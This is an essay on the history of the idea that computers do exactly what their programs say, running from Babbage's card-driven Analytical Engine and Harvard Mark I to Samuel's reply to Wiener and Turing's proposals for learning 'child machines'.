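# The ideal of total programmed control over computers: its origins in early computing and its influence on expectations of learned systems

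## How computers came to be controlled by written instructions

The ideal of total programmed control is a set of expectations about computers that developed in the early decades of computing. People who hold it expect a computer to do exactly what its written instructions say. They also expect the programmer to know beforehand what the machine will do, and to be able to write down everything it should do before it starts. The ideal is open to question again with systems that acquire most of their behaviour through training, because nobody writes that behaviour out line by line.

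The ideal of total programmed control requires a machine that can follow written instructions, and engineers took about a century to build one. Until the 1940s a "computer" was usually a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*, many thousands of human clerks worked as computers in commerce, government and research, calculating by fixed methods. These clerks did arithmetic and also kept track of what to do next, such as repeating a step ten times, stopping when the remainder was small enough, or turning to another sheet if a number came out negative. Engineers call this second task "control". Machines took over some of the arithmetic early (Blaise Pascal built an adding machine in 1642), but control stayed largely with people for another three centuries.

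### Babbage's cards

The English mathematician Charles Babbage (1791–1871) set out around 1820 to build the Difference Engine, a machine for producing mathematical tables by repeated addition, a procedure fixed by its gearing. For example, the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and these differences always grow by 2. A machine that can only add can therefore produce the next square by adding 2 to the last difference and adding the result to the last square.

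In 1833 Babbage turned to a more general machine, the Analytical Engine, which was to carry out any sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions its user required. *How Charles Babbage Invented the Computer* (Rojas, 2023) traces the design through the surviving drawings. The engine would keep numbers in a "store", made of columns of toothed wheels, and do arithmetic in a separate "mill". Babbage first meant to fix the order of operations with pins on a rotating barrel, as in a music box, so a new calculation would have meant moving the pins. Around 1836 he adopted punched cards instead, borrowed from the Jacquard loom, where they determined the pattern in the cloth. The barrels stayed in the design at a lower level. When a card specified a multiplication, the barrels would drive the many small mechanical movements needed to perform it.

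One chain of cards, the operation cards, listed the operations in order. A separate chain of variable cards specified where in the store each operation got its numbers and put its result. As Haigh and Priestley (2016) explain in *Where Code Comes From*, most long calculations repeat the same group of steps, and punching a fresh card for every repetition would have been wasteful. Babbage therefore planned to wind the chain of cards backwards, with special "combinatorial cards" among the operation cards to trigger the rewinding, but the scheme stayed provisional for years. He did not draw up lists of the operations his engine would support until 1844. Besides arithmetic, they included a new operation, "Ascertaining if any Variable = 0". Its card would carry a number, and if the variable was zero, the engine would skip that many cards. Babbage's sheet *Ascertaining if a variable = 0*, dated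 22 May 1845, covers how the engine would perform this test under his latest plans, along with a test for whether a variable is positive or negative.

The zero test let a person use a card to control which card came next, just as an arithmetic card let them order an addition. The order of the cards alone no longer determined the order of the steps in a run, which could now also depend on the value of a variable. Whoever punches a skip card specifies what will happen if the variable is zero and what will happen if it is not, without having to know which case will occur.

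Nobody built the Analytical Engine, and historians disagree about whether Babbage wrote programs for it. Rojas calls the stream of operation cards a program, and dates Babbage's first programs to 1836 and 1837. Haigh and Priestley reserve the word for a series of instructions that directs a computer through a task without human intervention, and argue that nobody in the 1840s had formulated that idea. Babbage's collaborator Ada Lovelace, whose sentence about ordering the Engine became a classic statement of what machines can and cannot do, published a table in 1843 that many people call the first program. Haigh and Priestley consider it closer to a record of one run, because it leaves out the information needed to direct the engine through its loops. The date of the zero test supports their narrower usage, because in 1837 Babbage could list arithmetic operations but had not settled how the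 cards would direct their repetition.

### Tape, glue and written directions

No one took up the project again for about ninety years. Offices used punched-card machines that sorted or tabulated, and operators carried the cards from one machine to the next, so people did most of what a program does now.

The Harvard Mark I automated long sequences of arithmetic. IBM engineers built it with Howard Aiken of Harvard and presented it to the university in August 1944. Aiken knew of Babbage, but History of Information's *Key Aspects of the Development of the Harvard Mark 1* suggests that he had read Babbage's autobiography and not the volume with the detailed designs. It argues that he would otherwise have included a conditional branch, an instruction that selects between two courses of action according to a result. The mathematician and naval officer Grace Hopper edited the machine's manual, which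 Harvard's Collection of Historical Scientific Instruments, in *Harvard IBM Mark I*, calls the first programming textbook.

The Harvard Computation Laboratory's *A Manual of Operation for the Automatic Sequence Controlled Calculator* (1946) shows what a written instruction looked like. On Mark I each instruction, then called an order, was a line of holes across a paper tape, with three fields called Out, In and Miscellaneous. Each of the machine's seventy-two "storage counters" could hold a number and add another to it, and each had a code. Counter 3 had the code 21 and counter 71 had the code 7321, so the line 21, 7321, 7 added the number in counter 3 to the number in counter 71. Changing the last entry from 7 to 732 made the machine subtract, because code 32 operated a relay that sent out the number's complement instead of the number itself.

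The 7 by itself meant "continue operation". According to the manual, most mechanisms run until someone signals them to stop. Mark I ran only as long as each line repeated the command to continue, and it halted at the first line that lacked it. The laboratory used this as a safeguard. Code 64 counted as a command to continue only if a chosen quantity was smaller than a tolerance the mathematician had set, so a calculation that had gone wrong would stop the machine.

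Even here, one written line could start several actions. The code for multiplication, 761, passed control to a mechanism inside the multiplying unit. This mechanism built a table of the nine multiples of one factor, called for the other factor, added up the multiples it needed and then returned control to the tape. Some settings were not on the tape at all. Before a run, someone had to plug wires by hand to fix the position of the decimal point in products. Aiken concedes in his preface that the staff had hardly finished their plugging instructions before the code book was out of date.

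Mark I had no order for going back to an earlier line. To repeat a block of orders, the staff glued the ends of the tape together into a loop, which Haigh and Priestley strongly suspect is the origin of the programming term "loop". When the tape had gone round often enough, an order halted the machine, and an operator replaced the loop in the reader with the next tape. This was practical because one trip round a loop took minutes. The mathematician could not always be in the room, so a full statement of a job included both coded orders for the machine and directions that the laboratory wrote for the operators in ordinary sentences.

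IBM extended the method in its Selective Sequence Electronic Calculator of 1948, which could take its next instruction from any of several dozen tape readers. Some of its tape rolls weighed 400 pounds, and the staff needed a lift to move them.

### ENIAC and EDVAC

ENIAC, which John Mauchly, J. Presper Eckert and their colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania completed in 1945, calculated with vacuum tubes. Paper tape could not deliver instructions fast enough to keep these circuits busy, and no operator could change tapes every few seconds.

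ENIAC's designers did not use coded orders. Their machine consisted of dozens of units, including adders, a multiplier and units for looking up tables. When a unit finished its task, it sent an electrical signal, the "program pulse", along a wire to another unit, which then started working. The next operation depended on where the wire was plugged in and how the receiving unit's switches were set. Preparing ENIAC for a new problem meant rewiring it, and women did much of this work. The team called the result a "set-up" and recorded it in a diagram of cables and switch positions.

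A unit called the "master programmer", a pair of boxes full of electronics, controlled ENIAC's loops and conditional branches. It contained counters and "steppers", and each stepper could send a pulse along any of up to six paths. By counting how often a sequence had run, the master programmer could manage up to ten nested loops. A signal on a special input ended a loop at once. The designers used this to create conditional branches, treating each alternative as a loop that would run at most once. ENIAC was therefore fully automatic once it started, but its instructions existed as a physical arrangement of cables, which nobody could read off as a list.

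The mathematician John von Neumann, who had joined the ENIAC group's discussions, wrote up a plan for a successor called EDVAC in the spring of 1945. EDVAC would return to Mark I's method of taking coded orders one at a time, but a single code would cover both arithmetic and control. One order might add two numbers, and the next might send the machine to a different point in the list of orders. Orders and data would share a memory with numbered locations. A program held in this way is called a stored program, and nearly all later computers descend from this design.

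In 1948 the Cambridge mathematician Max Newman gave the Royal Society an example of such an order, reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He called the places in memory "houses". An order might consist of the numbers 11, 13, 27 and 4, where 4 stands for addition. The machine then adds the contents of houses 11 and 13, puts the sum in house 27 and goes on to the next order.

Historians still disagree about who deserves credit for this design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to an abstract machine that Alan Turing described in 1936, and also credits Eckert with reaching the idea of storing instructions independently. Haigh and Priestley stress the practical need for a control system that could keep up with electronics. They also consider the merging of arithmetic and control into one code more important than the better-known step of storing instructions in memory.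 That ranking is persuasive for the history of control, because ENIAC ran a program in the new style from read-only memory in April 1948, before any machine had run one from writable memory. The University of Manchester's experimental computer did that on 21 June 1948, with a program of seventeen instructions.

EDVAC's design also let the memory address on which an order acted change while the program ran. The orders in memory halfway through a run might therefore differ from those the programmer had written.

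### From circuits to texts

The meaning of the word "program" changed as machines changed. De Mol and Bullynck (2021), in *What's in a name?*, trace it to Greek words for "before" and "writing". It meant a written notice of things to come, such as the order of pieces at a concert. By 1870 an American inventor had patented a "programme clock" that struck at preset times, for places such as factories, stations and schools. Radio engineers later used the terms "program circuits" and "program switching" for the equipment that connected broadcasts to stations. In these trades the word came to mean the automatic execution of a schedule.

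Haigh and Priestley trace the earliest use of "programming" for computers to the ENIAC project. De Mol and Bullynck found earlier uses of the word in IBM's patents. A 1937 patent describes a way to "program the sequence of transfers" in an accounting machine, and a patent by the team that built Mark I mentions a "program tape". The mathematicians at Harvard dropped the word and wrote of "sequences" and "coding". The word probably still came into general use in computing through ENIAC, but the patents show that engineers brought it from automatic switching.

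The ENIAC team first used "program" to describe something that circuits did. A June 1944 progress report described two units as "automatically programmed" to receive numbers when a pulse arrived. By late 1945 the team was using "programming techniques" for the ways people planned a set-up, and by early 1947 "program" was becoming the established noun for a coded sequence of instructions. In 1949 the British mathematician Douglas Hartree defined programming as drawing up a schedule of operations.

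The last step, in which "program" came to mean a written text, appears in papers written within a few weeks of each other on the Whirlwind computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In November 1952, a memorandum defined a program as a sequence of actions by which a computer handles a problem. In December, another paper defined it as an ordered sequence of words, written to be typed on tape and put through a translating program. The 1958 definition of the programming language ALGOL confirmed the change by calling suitable combinations of statements and declarations "programs". Translation also meant that the text could differ from the orders the computer executed. In FORTRAN, which IBM released in 1957, a programmer wrote something close to ordinary mathematical notation, and another program turned it into those orders.

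### Obedience, foresight and complete specification

Once people could write a program as a text, they could make three claims about it. The first is obedience, that a machine carries out only its instructions. The second is foresight, that whoever writes the instructions can know in advance what the machine will do. The third is complete specification, that people can write down all the behaviour they want before the machine runs. The ideal of total control combines all three claims, though a person can accept any one of them and reject the other two.

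Babbage's hopes for the Difference Engine show that a machine can follow its mechanism exactly even when its user cannot predict the result. In 1822 he wrote to the chemist Humphry Davy that the machine would solve equations for which nobody yet had a method of solution. Swade's *Automatic Computation* describes the procedure. The user turns a handle, and each cycle produces the next value of a mathematical expression. When all the result wheels stand at zero, the number of cycles gives a solution. Babbage's second Difference Engine had a bell that could signal this. If the equation has no solution, the bell never rings and the machine runs for as long as someone turns the handle. The user turns it to find out whether the bell will ring, and when.

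Even if a computer follows its instructions exactly, people may not be able to write complete instructions for every task. Lovelace suggested that the Analytical Engine might compose elaborate music. Someone could accept that the engine would follow its punched cards exactly and still doubt that anyone can write down in advance what makes a piece of music good.

People can sometimes predict what a machine will do even when it fails to follow its instructions. A technician who knows that a certain relay always sticks can predict the wrong total that the machine will print. The early builders took such failures seriously and included checks against them. Swade reports that Babbage did not assume a calculating engine would be infallible just because it was mechanical, and that he designed security devices to protect its results. The Harvard staff wrote every line of Mark I's tapes but still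 had the machine check its own figures.

Complete specification concerns what people want, whether or not a machine is involved. A specification states what a program should do, separately from the program itself, and writing one is a different job from writing the program. Someone making a table can say exactly what it should contain, such as the square of every whole number up to a million, without any confidence that a given machine will produce it. A programmer may also foresee every step a program will take when the customer cannot say what would count as a good result. Because the claims are independent, an argument that refutes foresight may not affect obedience, and a machine's perfect obedience is not evidence that anyone asked it for the right thing.

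### A small program, step by step

A short example shows what foresight amounts to when it succeeds. The program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. It uses two variables, i for counting and s for the running sum:

- Set s and i to 0.
- While i is less than n, add 1 to i and then add i to s.

The machine's state at a given moment consists of the values of its variables and its place in the program. For n = 3, the whole run goes as follows.

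| Step | What happens | i | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set s and i to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Is 0 less than 3? Yes, go on | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Add 1 to i | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Add i to s | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Is 1 less than 3? Yes, go on | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Add 1 to i | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | Add i to s | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | Is 2 less than 3? Yes, go on | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | Add 1 to i | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | Add i to s | 3 | 6 |
| 11 | Is 3 less than 3? No, stop | 3 | 6 |

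The program stops with s at 6, which is 1 + 2 + 3. The table contains everything about the run at the level of the program. For instance, it shows that the sum is behind the count after step 6, when i is already 2 and s is still 1, and that step 7 brings the sum up to date. The place in the program matters as much as the numbers. The variables have the same values after step 5 as after step 4, but after step 4 the machine is about to make a comparison, and after step 5 it is about to add.

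The codes in the Mark I manual are enough to write the loop for that machine. In this version, counter 3 holds i, counter 71 holds s, and the operator sets two banks of dials to the constants 1 (code 741) and n (code 742). Code 74 belongs to the counter that the laboratory used for checks.

| Out | In | Misc. | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 74 | 7 | Clear the check counter |
| 742 | 74 | 7 | Put n into it |
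| 21 | 74 | 71 | Subtract i from it |
| | | 64 | Continue only if n − i is above zero |
| 741 | 21 | 7 | Add 1 to i |
| 21 | 7321 | 7 | Add i to s |

The last line is the manual's own example of an addition. None of the six lines tells the machine to go back to the top. They repeat because the ends of the tape are glued together to form a loop. The orders that set s and i to 0 must run only once, so they go on a separate strip, which the operator runs first and then replaces with the loop. In a code like EDVAC's, the return to the top is another order in the list, so the operator doesn't have to change tapes.

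For any whole number n from 0 upwards, a trace of this kind has 3n + 2 steps, so for n = 1,000,000 it would run to 3,000,002 lines. The formula for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, n(n + 1)/2, gives the answer, 500,000,500,000, without a trace. But the table above covers only n = 3, and showing that the program gives the right sum for every n takes a proof.

The table also doesn't show whether the program does what somebody wanted. If n = −2, the program stops at once with s at 0, because 0 is not less than −2. The machine has followed its instructions, and the author could easily have foreseen the result. Whether the program should give 0 for a negative number or report a mistake depends on a decision that isn't in its text.

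In a learned system, a training procedure sets many numerical values, and these values determine how the system behaves more than any rules a person has written. Programmers still write the code that does the arithmetic, and a patient reader could trace it as described above, but the trace would be mostly numbers that no one chose and whose meaning no one wrote down.

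## The view that a machine does only what it is ordered to do

Ada Lovelace wrote the best-known statement of this view. In 1843 she published an English translation of an article by the Italian military engineer Luigi Menabrea on the Analytical Engine, and added notes longer than the article. In Note G, the last of these *Notes by the Translator*, she wrote that the engine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

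Note G begins with a warning about "exaggerated ideas" of the engine's powers. Lovelace thought people tended to overrate a remarkable new thing and then to underrate it when they discovered their mistake, and she wanted to prevent both. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It can carry out a mathematical analysis, but it cannot discover truths that nobody knows yet. *Reading Note G*, an article in Digital Humanities Quarterly, connects this passage to Menabrea's remark that the machine is "not a thinking being" and only acts according to the laws people impose on it.

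To guard against underrating the engine, Lovelace listed what people could order it to do. It could handle numbers of any size, apply the rules of algebraic signs, replace one formula with another and change its procedure whenever a specified condition occurred. She finished with a table of the steps for computing Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in many mathematical formulas. The seventh operation in the table produces either zero or a positive number, and the engine continues differently in each case. Her phrase "whatever we know how to order" therefore covers a great deal, and its limit depends on human knowledge.

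In her other notes, Lovelace accepts that the orders could be wrong, and she expects people to use the engine for calculations whose answers they do not know. In Note A she grants that even if the mechanism never errs, "the cards may give it wrong orders". She thought this less likely than a slip in ordinary calculation, because someone has to work out the cards for a formula only once and can then use them for any numbers. In Note F she points out that the engine can do a calculation nobody has worked through before, as long as people know the series of operations. They might even invent formulas arbitrarily and let the engine produce numbers they "might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she considered this little more than a philosophical amusement.

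### Babbage and errors in tables

An obedient machine appealed to Babbage partly because human computers made so many mistakes. In 1821 he and his friend John Herschel compared two sets of astronomical calculations, made by two people working separately, and found so many discrepancies that Babbage wished steam had done the work. By the following June he had built a small model of a calculating machine. Collier and MacLachlan, in *Charles Babbage And the Engines of Perfection*, quote his announcement that the machine would also set the type, so that printed tables would be free from even "the possibility of error". Lovelace gave the example of four calculations astronomers had published of about 295 numbers that describe irregularities in the moon's motion. The four calculations disagreed about the sign of fourteen numbers and agreed exactly on only 101.

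Swade cautions that removing errors was only one of Babbage's aims, and that Babbage cared more about the engines' mathematical uses. The emphasis on errors comes largely from Dionysius Lardner, a popular lecturer who toured the industrial cities of northern England in 1834. Lardner's hosts thought the mathematics too hard for their audiences, so he focused on errors in printed tables, of which publishers had acknowledged more than 3,700 in forty volumes.

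Babbage had remedies for mistakes that entered through the machine, the numbers or the cards. His manuscript of December 1837, *On the Mathematical Powers of the Calculating Engine*, lays down that every movement must happen as intended or stop or break the engine. His later Difference Engine No. 2 shows how this could work. Swade quotes Babbage's boast that the engine "will calculate rightly or not at all". Wedges entered between the teeth of the number wheels at set points in each cycle. A wedge pushed a slightly displaced wheel back into position, but if the wheel was more than 2¼ degrees out, the wedge hit a tooth and the engine jammed.

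The Analytical Engine would print every constant as it entered the store, so that whoever had supplied the figures could check them. Babbage suggested colouring the cards to help catch wrong ones: white for addition, yellow for subtraction, blue for multiplication and green for division. The superintendent could then count the cards of each colour and compare the totals with the formula. A count would not reveal a card in the wrong place, so Babbage also proposed giving the constants simple values, working out the formula by hand and comparing the answer with the engine's. Petricek (2015), in *Miscomputation*, quotes his conclusion that after three or four agreeing cases "it is scarcely possible that there can be any error".

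Petricek considers this far too optimistic for modern programs, but it made more sense for the cards Babbage had in 1837. Suppose a formula calls for a + b but someone has put in a multiplication card. A trial with 2 and 2 hides the mistake because both operations give 4, but a trial with 3 and 5 gives 15 instead of 8. Babbage had not yet listed the zero test among the engine's operations. Without it, a chain of cards performs the same operations in every run, so a wrong card affects every trial and usually shows up quickly.

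Each zero test lets a run take either of two routes, so ten tests in a row allow up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes. Four trials can follow at most four of them, and a wrong card off those routes stays hidden until someone enters numbers that lead the engine to it. The engine then carries out the wrong order as exactly as it would the right one. People were slow to see how serious this problem was. Petricek cites a comment from about 1949 that coding errors, like hardware faults, would become infrequent in time.

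Babbage and Lovelace both used the phrase "complete control". Babbage meant the control that mechanism gives people over number, and Lovelace meant the control that the engine gives them over the handling of symbols. Henry Babbage, in *The Analytical Engine* (1888), went further and described his father's machine as "the slave of the mathematician carrying out his orders". These phrases express great confidence that the machine will do as it is told, but they do not imply that the mathematician already knows the result of the calculation.

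### Reassuring the public

Lovelace's sentence attracted new attention when electronic computers appeared. Douglas Hartree quoted it in his book *Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1949), but he thought it did not rule out electronic equipment that could "think for itself", or that could acquire something like a conditioned reflex and so have a basis for learning. He found the question exciting, though he did not think the machines built or planned by then had this ability.

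Other people in computing used a blunter version of this view to calm the public. In *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines* (1960), Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, recalled that computer builders had answered newspaper headlines about "giant brains" by insisting that their machines only did arithmetic. This is one person's recollection, and Armer favoured research on intelligent machines, so he had a reason to put such denials down to public relations. Still, he was describing his own profession, and his account suggests that computer builders chose their words partly to reassure worried readers.

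The claim that a machine "only does arithmetic" also differs from Lovelace's. She wrote that the Analytical Engine went beyond arithmetic as soon as Babbage thought of applying cards to it, because the cards let it combine general symbols in any order. A machine that only does arithmetic can still be harmful or unpredictable. It can calculate where an artillery shell will land, and its users do not know the answer beforehand.

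Journalists were still offering similar reassurance in the 1960s. In the Fortune magazine article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) discussed the fear that computers would become so intelligent that most people would have a humiliatingly inferior role. Burck replied that a computer's conclusions follow logically from the data and program people give it, and that a researcher who wants it to do something original must first painstakingly instruct it how to be original. Burck relied heavily on Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher whose own checkers program had learned to beat him.

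### Samuel's reply to Wiener

Samuel had set out his argument four years earlier, in the journal Science on 16 September 1960. He was replying to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had warned in the same journal that learning machines could become dangerous. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of the reply in abridged form.

Samuel begins by saying that a machine has no will, is not a genie, and does not work by magic. His central claim is that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", and the only exception he allows is an infrequent malfunction.

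Samuel argues that when a machine seems to want something, such as to win a game, the apparent intention is either one that the human programmer specified in advance or a "subsidiary intention" that follows from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer also specified. For example, a programmer might make winning the aim of a checkers program and give it rules for comparing positions. The program might then give up one piece to capture two, a sacrifice that nobody specifically ordered but that follows from the aim and the rules.

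Babbage had explained away the same kind of language in a footnote in 1837. He wrote that he found it convenient to describe machinery with words for mental acts. By "the engine knows", he meant that one of many possible results had occurred and had changed the arrangement of the parts, and that this change compelled the engine to continue in a predetermined way.

Samuel applied his argument even to machines that change their own instructions. According to Burck, he expected programs that would modify their own rules, program other machines and even design more powerful computers. But he insisted that a machine could do none of this until someone had shown it how to proceed.

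Samuel ends the passage in Science by arguing that anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

Samuel held much the same view two decades later. In March 1981 he sent the mathematician P. R. Masani his comments on "The Future of Automatic Machinery", a paper Wiener had written in the early 1950s. Samuel (1981) praised the paper as level-headed. In it, Wiener did not expect machines to develop an independent will, and he traced their dangers to "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought Wiener later had an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and judged these fears largely unjustified.

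Samuel's comments also weaken one of the grounds for the earlier paper's reassuring conclusion. Wiener had relied on computers being far less complex than brains. Samuel conceded that the gap had narrowed but maintained that the conclusion was "still valid". His comments offer no new argument about the machine's will, so the case still depends on what he wrote in 1960.

### From obedience to foresight

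Samuel makes a good case that a computer does only what it is ordered to do. If a computer is working correctly, its output depends only on its program and its data. This can be written as output = E(P, x), where P is the program, x is the data (including anything already in memory) and E is the machine's fixed way of carrying out instructions. This also holds for a program that rewrites itself, because the rewriting is part of what P does with x.

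The argument also supports holding people responsible for what a machine does. If a machine has no will, people cannot excuse themselves by blaming its decisions, because people wrote the program, supplied the data and chose to run it. But these may be different people. Samuel attributes the machine's apparent intentions to the programmer, who may never have met the people who supplied the data.

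Samuel's dilemma would not have troubled some of his colleagues. Burck reports that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first artificial-intelligence programs, considered people and computers equally determinate. In their view, genes program people at birth and experience shapes them afterward. If so, nothing comes out of a person that heredity and experience have not put in. Samuel's principle would then apply to people as well as machines, and it could not show that only people originate things. This objection does not refute the claim that machines do only what they are ordered to do, but Samuel's further claim that people will always stay on top because they are the originators needs separate support.

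To conclude from a machine's obedience that its programmer can foresee what it will do, Samuel would also have to assume that the programmer knows, before the program runs, everything that follows from the program and its data. The programmer would need to have the data in advance and be able to work out the consequences without running the program. No human programmer is "logically omniscient", as philosophers call someone who knows every consequence of what they know.

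The phrase "put in" makes this premise easy to miss. The program that sums the numbers from 1 to n can give only one answer for n = 1,000,000, and in that sense the programmer put the answer in. But a programmer who does not know the formula for the sum may have no idea what the answer is. Samuel's argument shows that the program and data determine the answer, whether or not anyone knows it.

Programmers can foresee some of what a program will do without predicting every step. For example, a programmer may be able to show that a checkers program will never make an illegal move, without knowing how any game will go. Showing this requires studying the particular program, because the general fact that machines obey their programs is not enough to establish it.

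Samuel's explanation of his checkers program counts against the extra premise. As Burck reports it, the machine beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a man years. A programmer who needs years to repeat the analysis cannot use it to predict the next move. The program also learned from the games it played, and Samuel could not have known all those games when he wrote it.

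Even when a machine does only what it is ordered to do, people cannot always specify fully what they want from it. Burck quotes Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who observed that people often recognise a pattern without knowing how they do it. If a machine can do only what people know how to order, this gap in their knowledge limits what they can order directly. Samuel accepted a limit of this kind. He thought that instructing a machine to be intelligent took more understanding than the machine itself would display, and he attributed the computer's limitations to people.

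Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of its makers. By 1964 researchers had built "adaptive" machines whose connections grew stronger automatically after successful responses. One of them, psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, could improve at recognising letters and numbers. Samuel thought it highly unlikely that such techniques would produce an independent machine, because nobody knew enough about the brain's connections to copy them. He guessed that building a reasonable copy was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. But his estimate concerned copying the brain, which the builders of today's learned systems did not have to do, because training sets the strengths of the connections.

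## The view that a learning machine will escape its maker's foresight

Doubts about the programmer's foresight are older than the first working stored-program computer. In a 1947 lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), which he had designed for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Alan Turing discussed the common remark that computing machines can only do what people instruct them to do. He agreed in the sense that a machine that does anything else has made a mistake. He also agreed that the builders meant at first to treat the machines as "slaves" and give them only jobs that someone had thought out in detail, so that the user would understand in principle what was going on all the time. But he did not see why people should always use computers this way.

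The ACE was to be a stored-program computer, so a program could alter its own instructions. Turing imagined instructions that would occasionally modify themselves when there was good reason to. After some time they might have "altered out of all recognition", while the machine still did useful calculations, perhaps getting the results its users had originally wanted much more efficiently. Nobody would have foreseen this progress when they put in the first instructions. He compared the machine to a pupil who has learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work, and he thought people would have to regard it as intelligent. He admitted that the ability to alter instructions did not get anyone very far by itself; someone still had to work out how a machine could learn from experience.

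Turing also argued in the lecture that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Logicians had shown that for certain formal systems no machine can sort every formula correctly into provable and unprovable, so a machine that never gives a wrong answer must sometimes give none. A critic might object that a human mathematician would look for new methods and eventually settle any given formula. Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine, because mathematicians make blunders when they try new methods, and other people overlook these and give them another chance. A machine with the same freedom could attempt every question, though it would sometimes be wrong.

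This argument goes a little further than the theorems, which show only that an infallible machine must leave some questions unanswered, not that a machine becomes intelligent when its users tolerate mistakes. But it does distinguish following instructions from being correct. Three years later Turing named two corresponding kinds of error. An "error of functioning" occurs when a fault makes the machine depart from its design, and an "error of conclusion" occurs when a machine working as designed produces a false statement. A program that generalises from past cases will sometimes make errors of conclusion. Babbage's wedges, which jammed the engine if a wheel was out of place, could catch only errors of functioning.

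### Unorganised machines

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a report he finished for the National Physical Laboratory in the summer of 1948, Turing answers an objection that any intelligence in a machine merely reflects its creator's. He compared this to crediting a teacher with a pupil's discoveries. The teacher would have imagined "in very broad outline" what the pupil might do, but would not expect to foresee the details.

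Most of the report is about machines that people could train. Engineers normally design a machine for a definite purpose, but Turing asked what would happen if someone connected a large number of identical units more or less at random. He called the result an "unorganised machine". In his simplest version each unit is in state 0 or 1, and takes its inputs from two units chosen at random. At every tick of a central clock the unit multiplies the previous states of those two units and subtracts the product from 1, so it goes to 0 only if both of them were at 1. He gave an example with five units:

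| Moment | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Unit 1 takes its inputs from units 2 and 3. Both are at 1 at moment 2, so unit 1 goes to 0 at moment 3. The states at moment 6 are the same as at moment 4, so the machine alternates between two patterns from then on. Five units have only 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns, so a repeat must come soon. A hundred units have 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The rule for each unit is just as simple, but nobody could draw up a full table of what the machine will do.

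Turing suggested that an infant's cortex is a machine of this kind and that upbringing organises it. A trainer could organise an artificial one with signals that block some connections and open others. He claimed that a trainer could train such a network to do any job if it had enough units. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, points out that this is false for the network as Turing defined it. For example, the network cannot be trained to output 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. Using the connections in pairs solves the problem.

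The trainer of another design, the "P-type" machine, needs only two signals, "pleasure" and "pain". A table lists what the machine does in each situation, but most of the entries are blank. When the machine reaches a situation with a blank entry, it picks an action at random, writes it into the table tentatively and carries it out. A pain signal cancels all the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal makes them all permanent, including any that had nothing to do with the success. The trainer never writes an entry and may not know what the entries are.

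The report had little chance to influence anyone at the time. The laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, dismissed it as a "schoolboy's essay", and Turing never published it. According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, the 1947 talk also remained unpublished in his lifetime, and he first properly published his ideas on intelligent machinery in a 1950 article.

### The child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) treated Lovelace's remark about the Analytical Engine as one of nine objections to the idea that machines can think. He agreed with Hartree that she had described the machines of her time and had not ruled out machines that learn. He added that the Engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could imitate any machine that moves in steps between definite states. If any such machine can learn, the Engine could have learned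 too with a suitable program.

Another version of the objection is that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency", mainly because he calculated hastily and made assumptions, such as that the voltage was the same in two places. He traced the objection to the false assumption that people immediately see every consequence of what they know. Samuel's 1960 argument guarantees foresight only if the same assumption holds. Turing's own surprises are fairly weak evidence, though, because a more careful engineer would have had fewer. His learning machine is a stronger example, because a teacher cannot find out what it has learnt just by being careful.

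Turing also doubted that people can write rules of conduct for every situation, even for traffic lights. A driver has a rule to stop at a red light and a rule to go at a green one, but a fault may turn on both lights together. The driver may decide that stopping is safest, and that decision may cause another difficulty later. Turing distinguished these rules, which a person can consciously follow, from "laws of behaviour" such as the physical laws that govern a person's body. A machine could therefore always obey exact laws even though nobody could write a complete set of rules for how it ought to behave.

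Turing's immediate reason for proposing that people teach machines was the work needed to program them. The article introduces the "imitation game", in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Turing would have been surprised if a machine needed more than about a billion binary digits of storage to play the game well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at that rate sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they discarded nothing.

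The arithmetic is roughly right. Writing a billion digits at a thousand a day takes a million days. To finish in fifty years, sixty people would each have to work about 333 days a year. At 250 days a year, the job would take eighty people. The estimate assumes that nobody has to rewrite anything, and it leaves out the time needed to decide what the program should contain. By comparison, the Manchester computer that Turing was using could store about 165,000 digits, which one person could write in 165 days.

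Turing wanted a faster method than writing a program that imitates an adult mind. He proposed writing one that imitates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the first program would be fairly short. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy.

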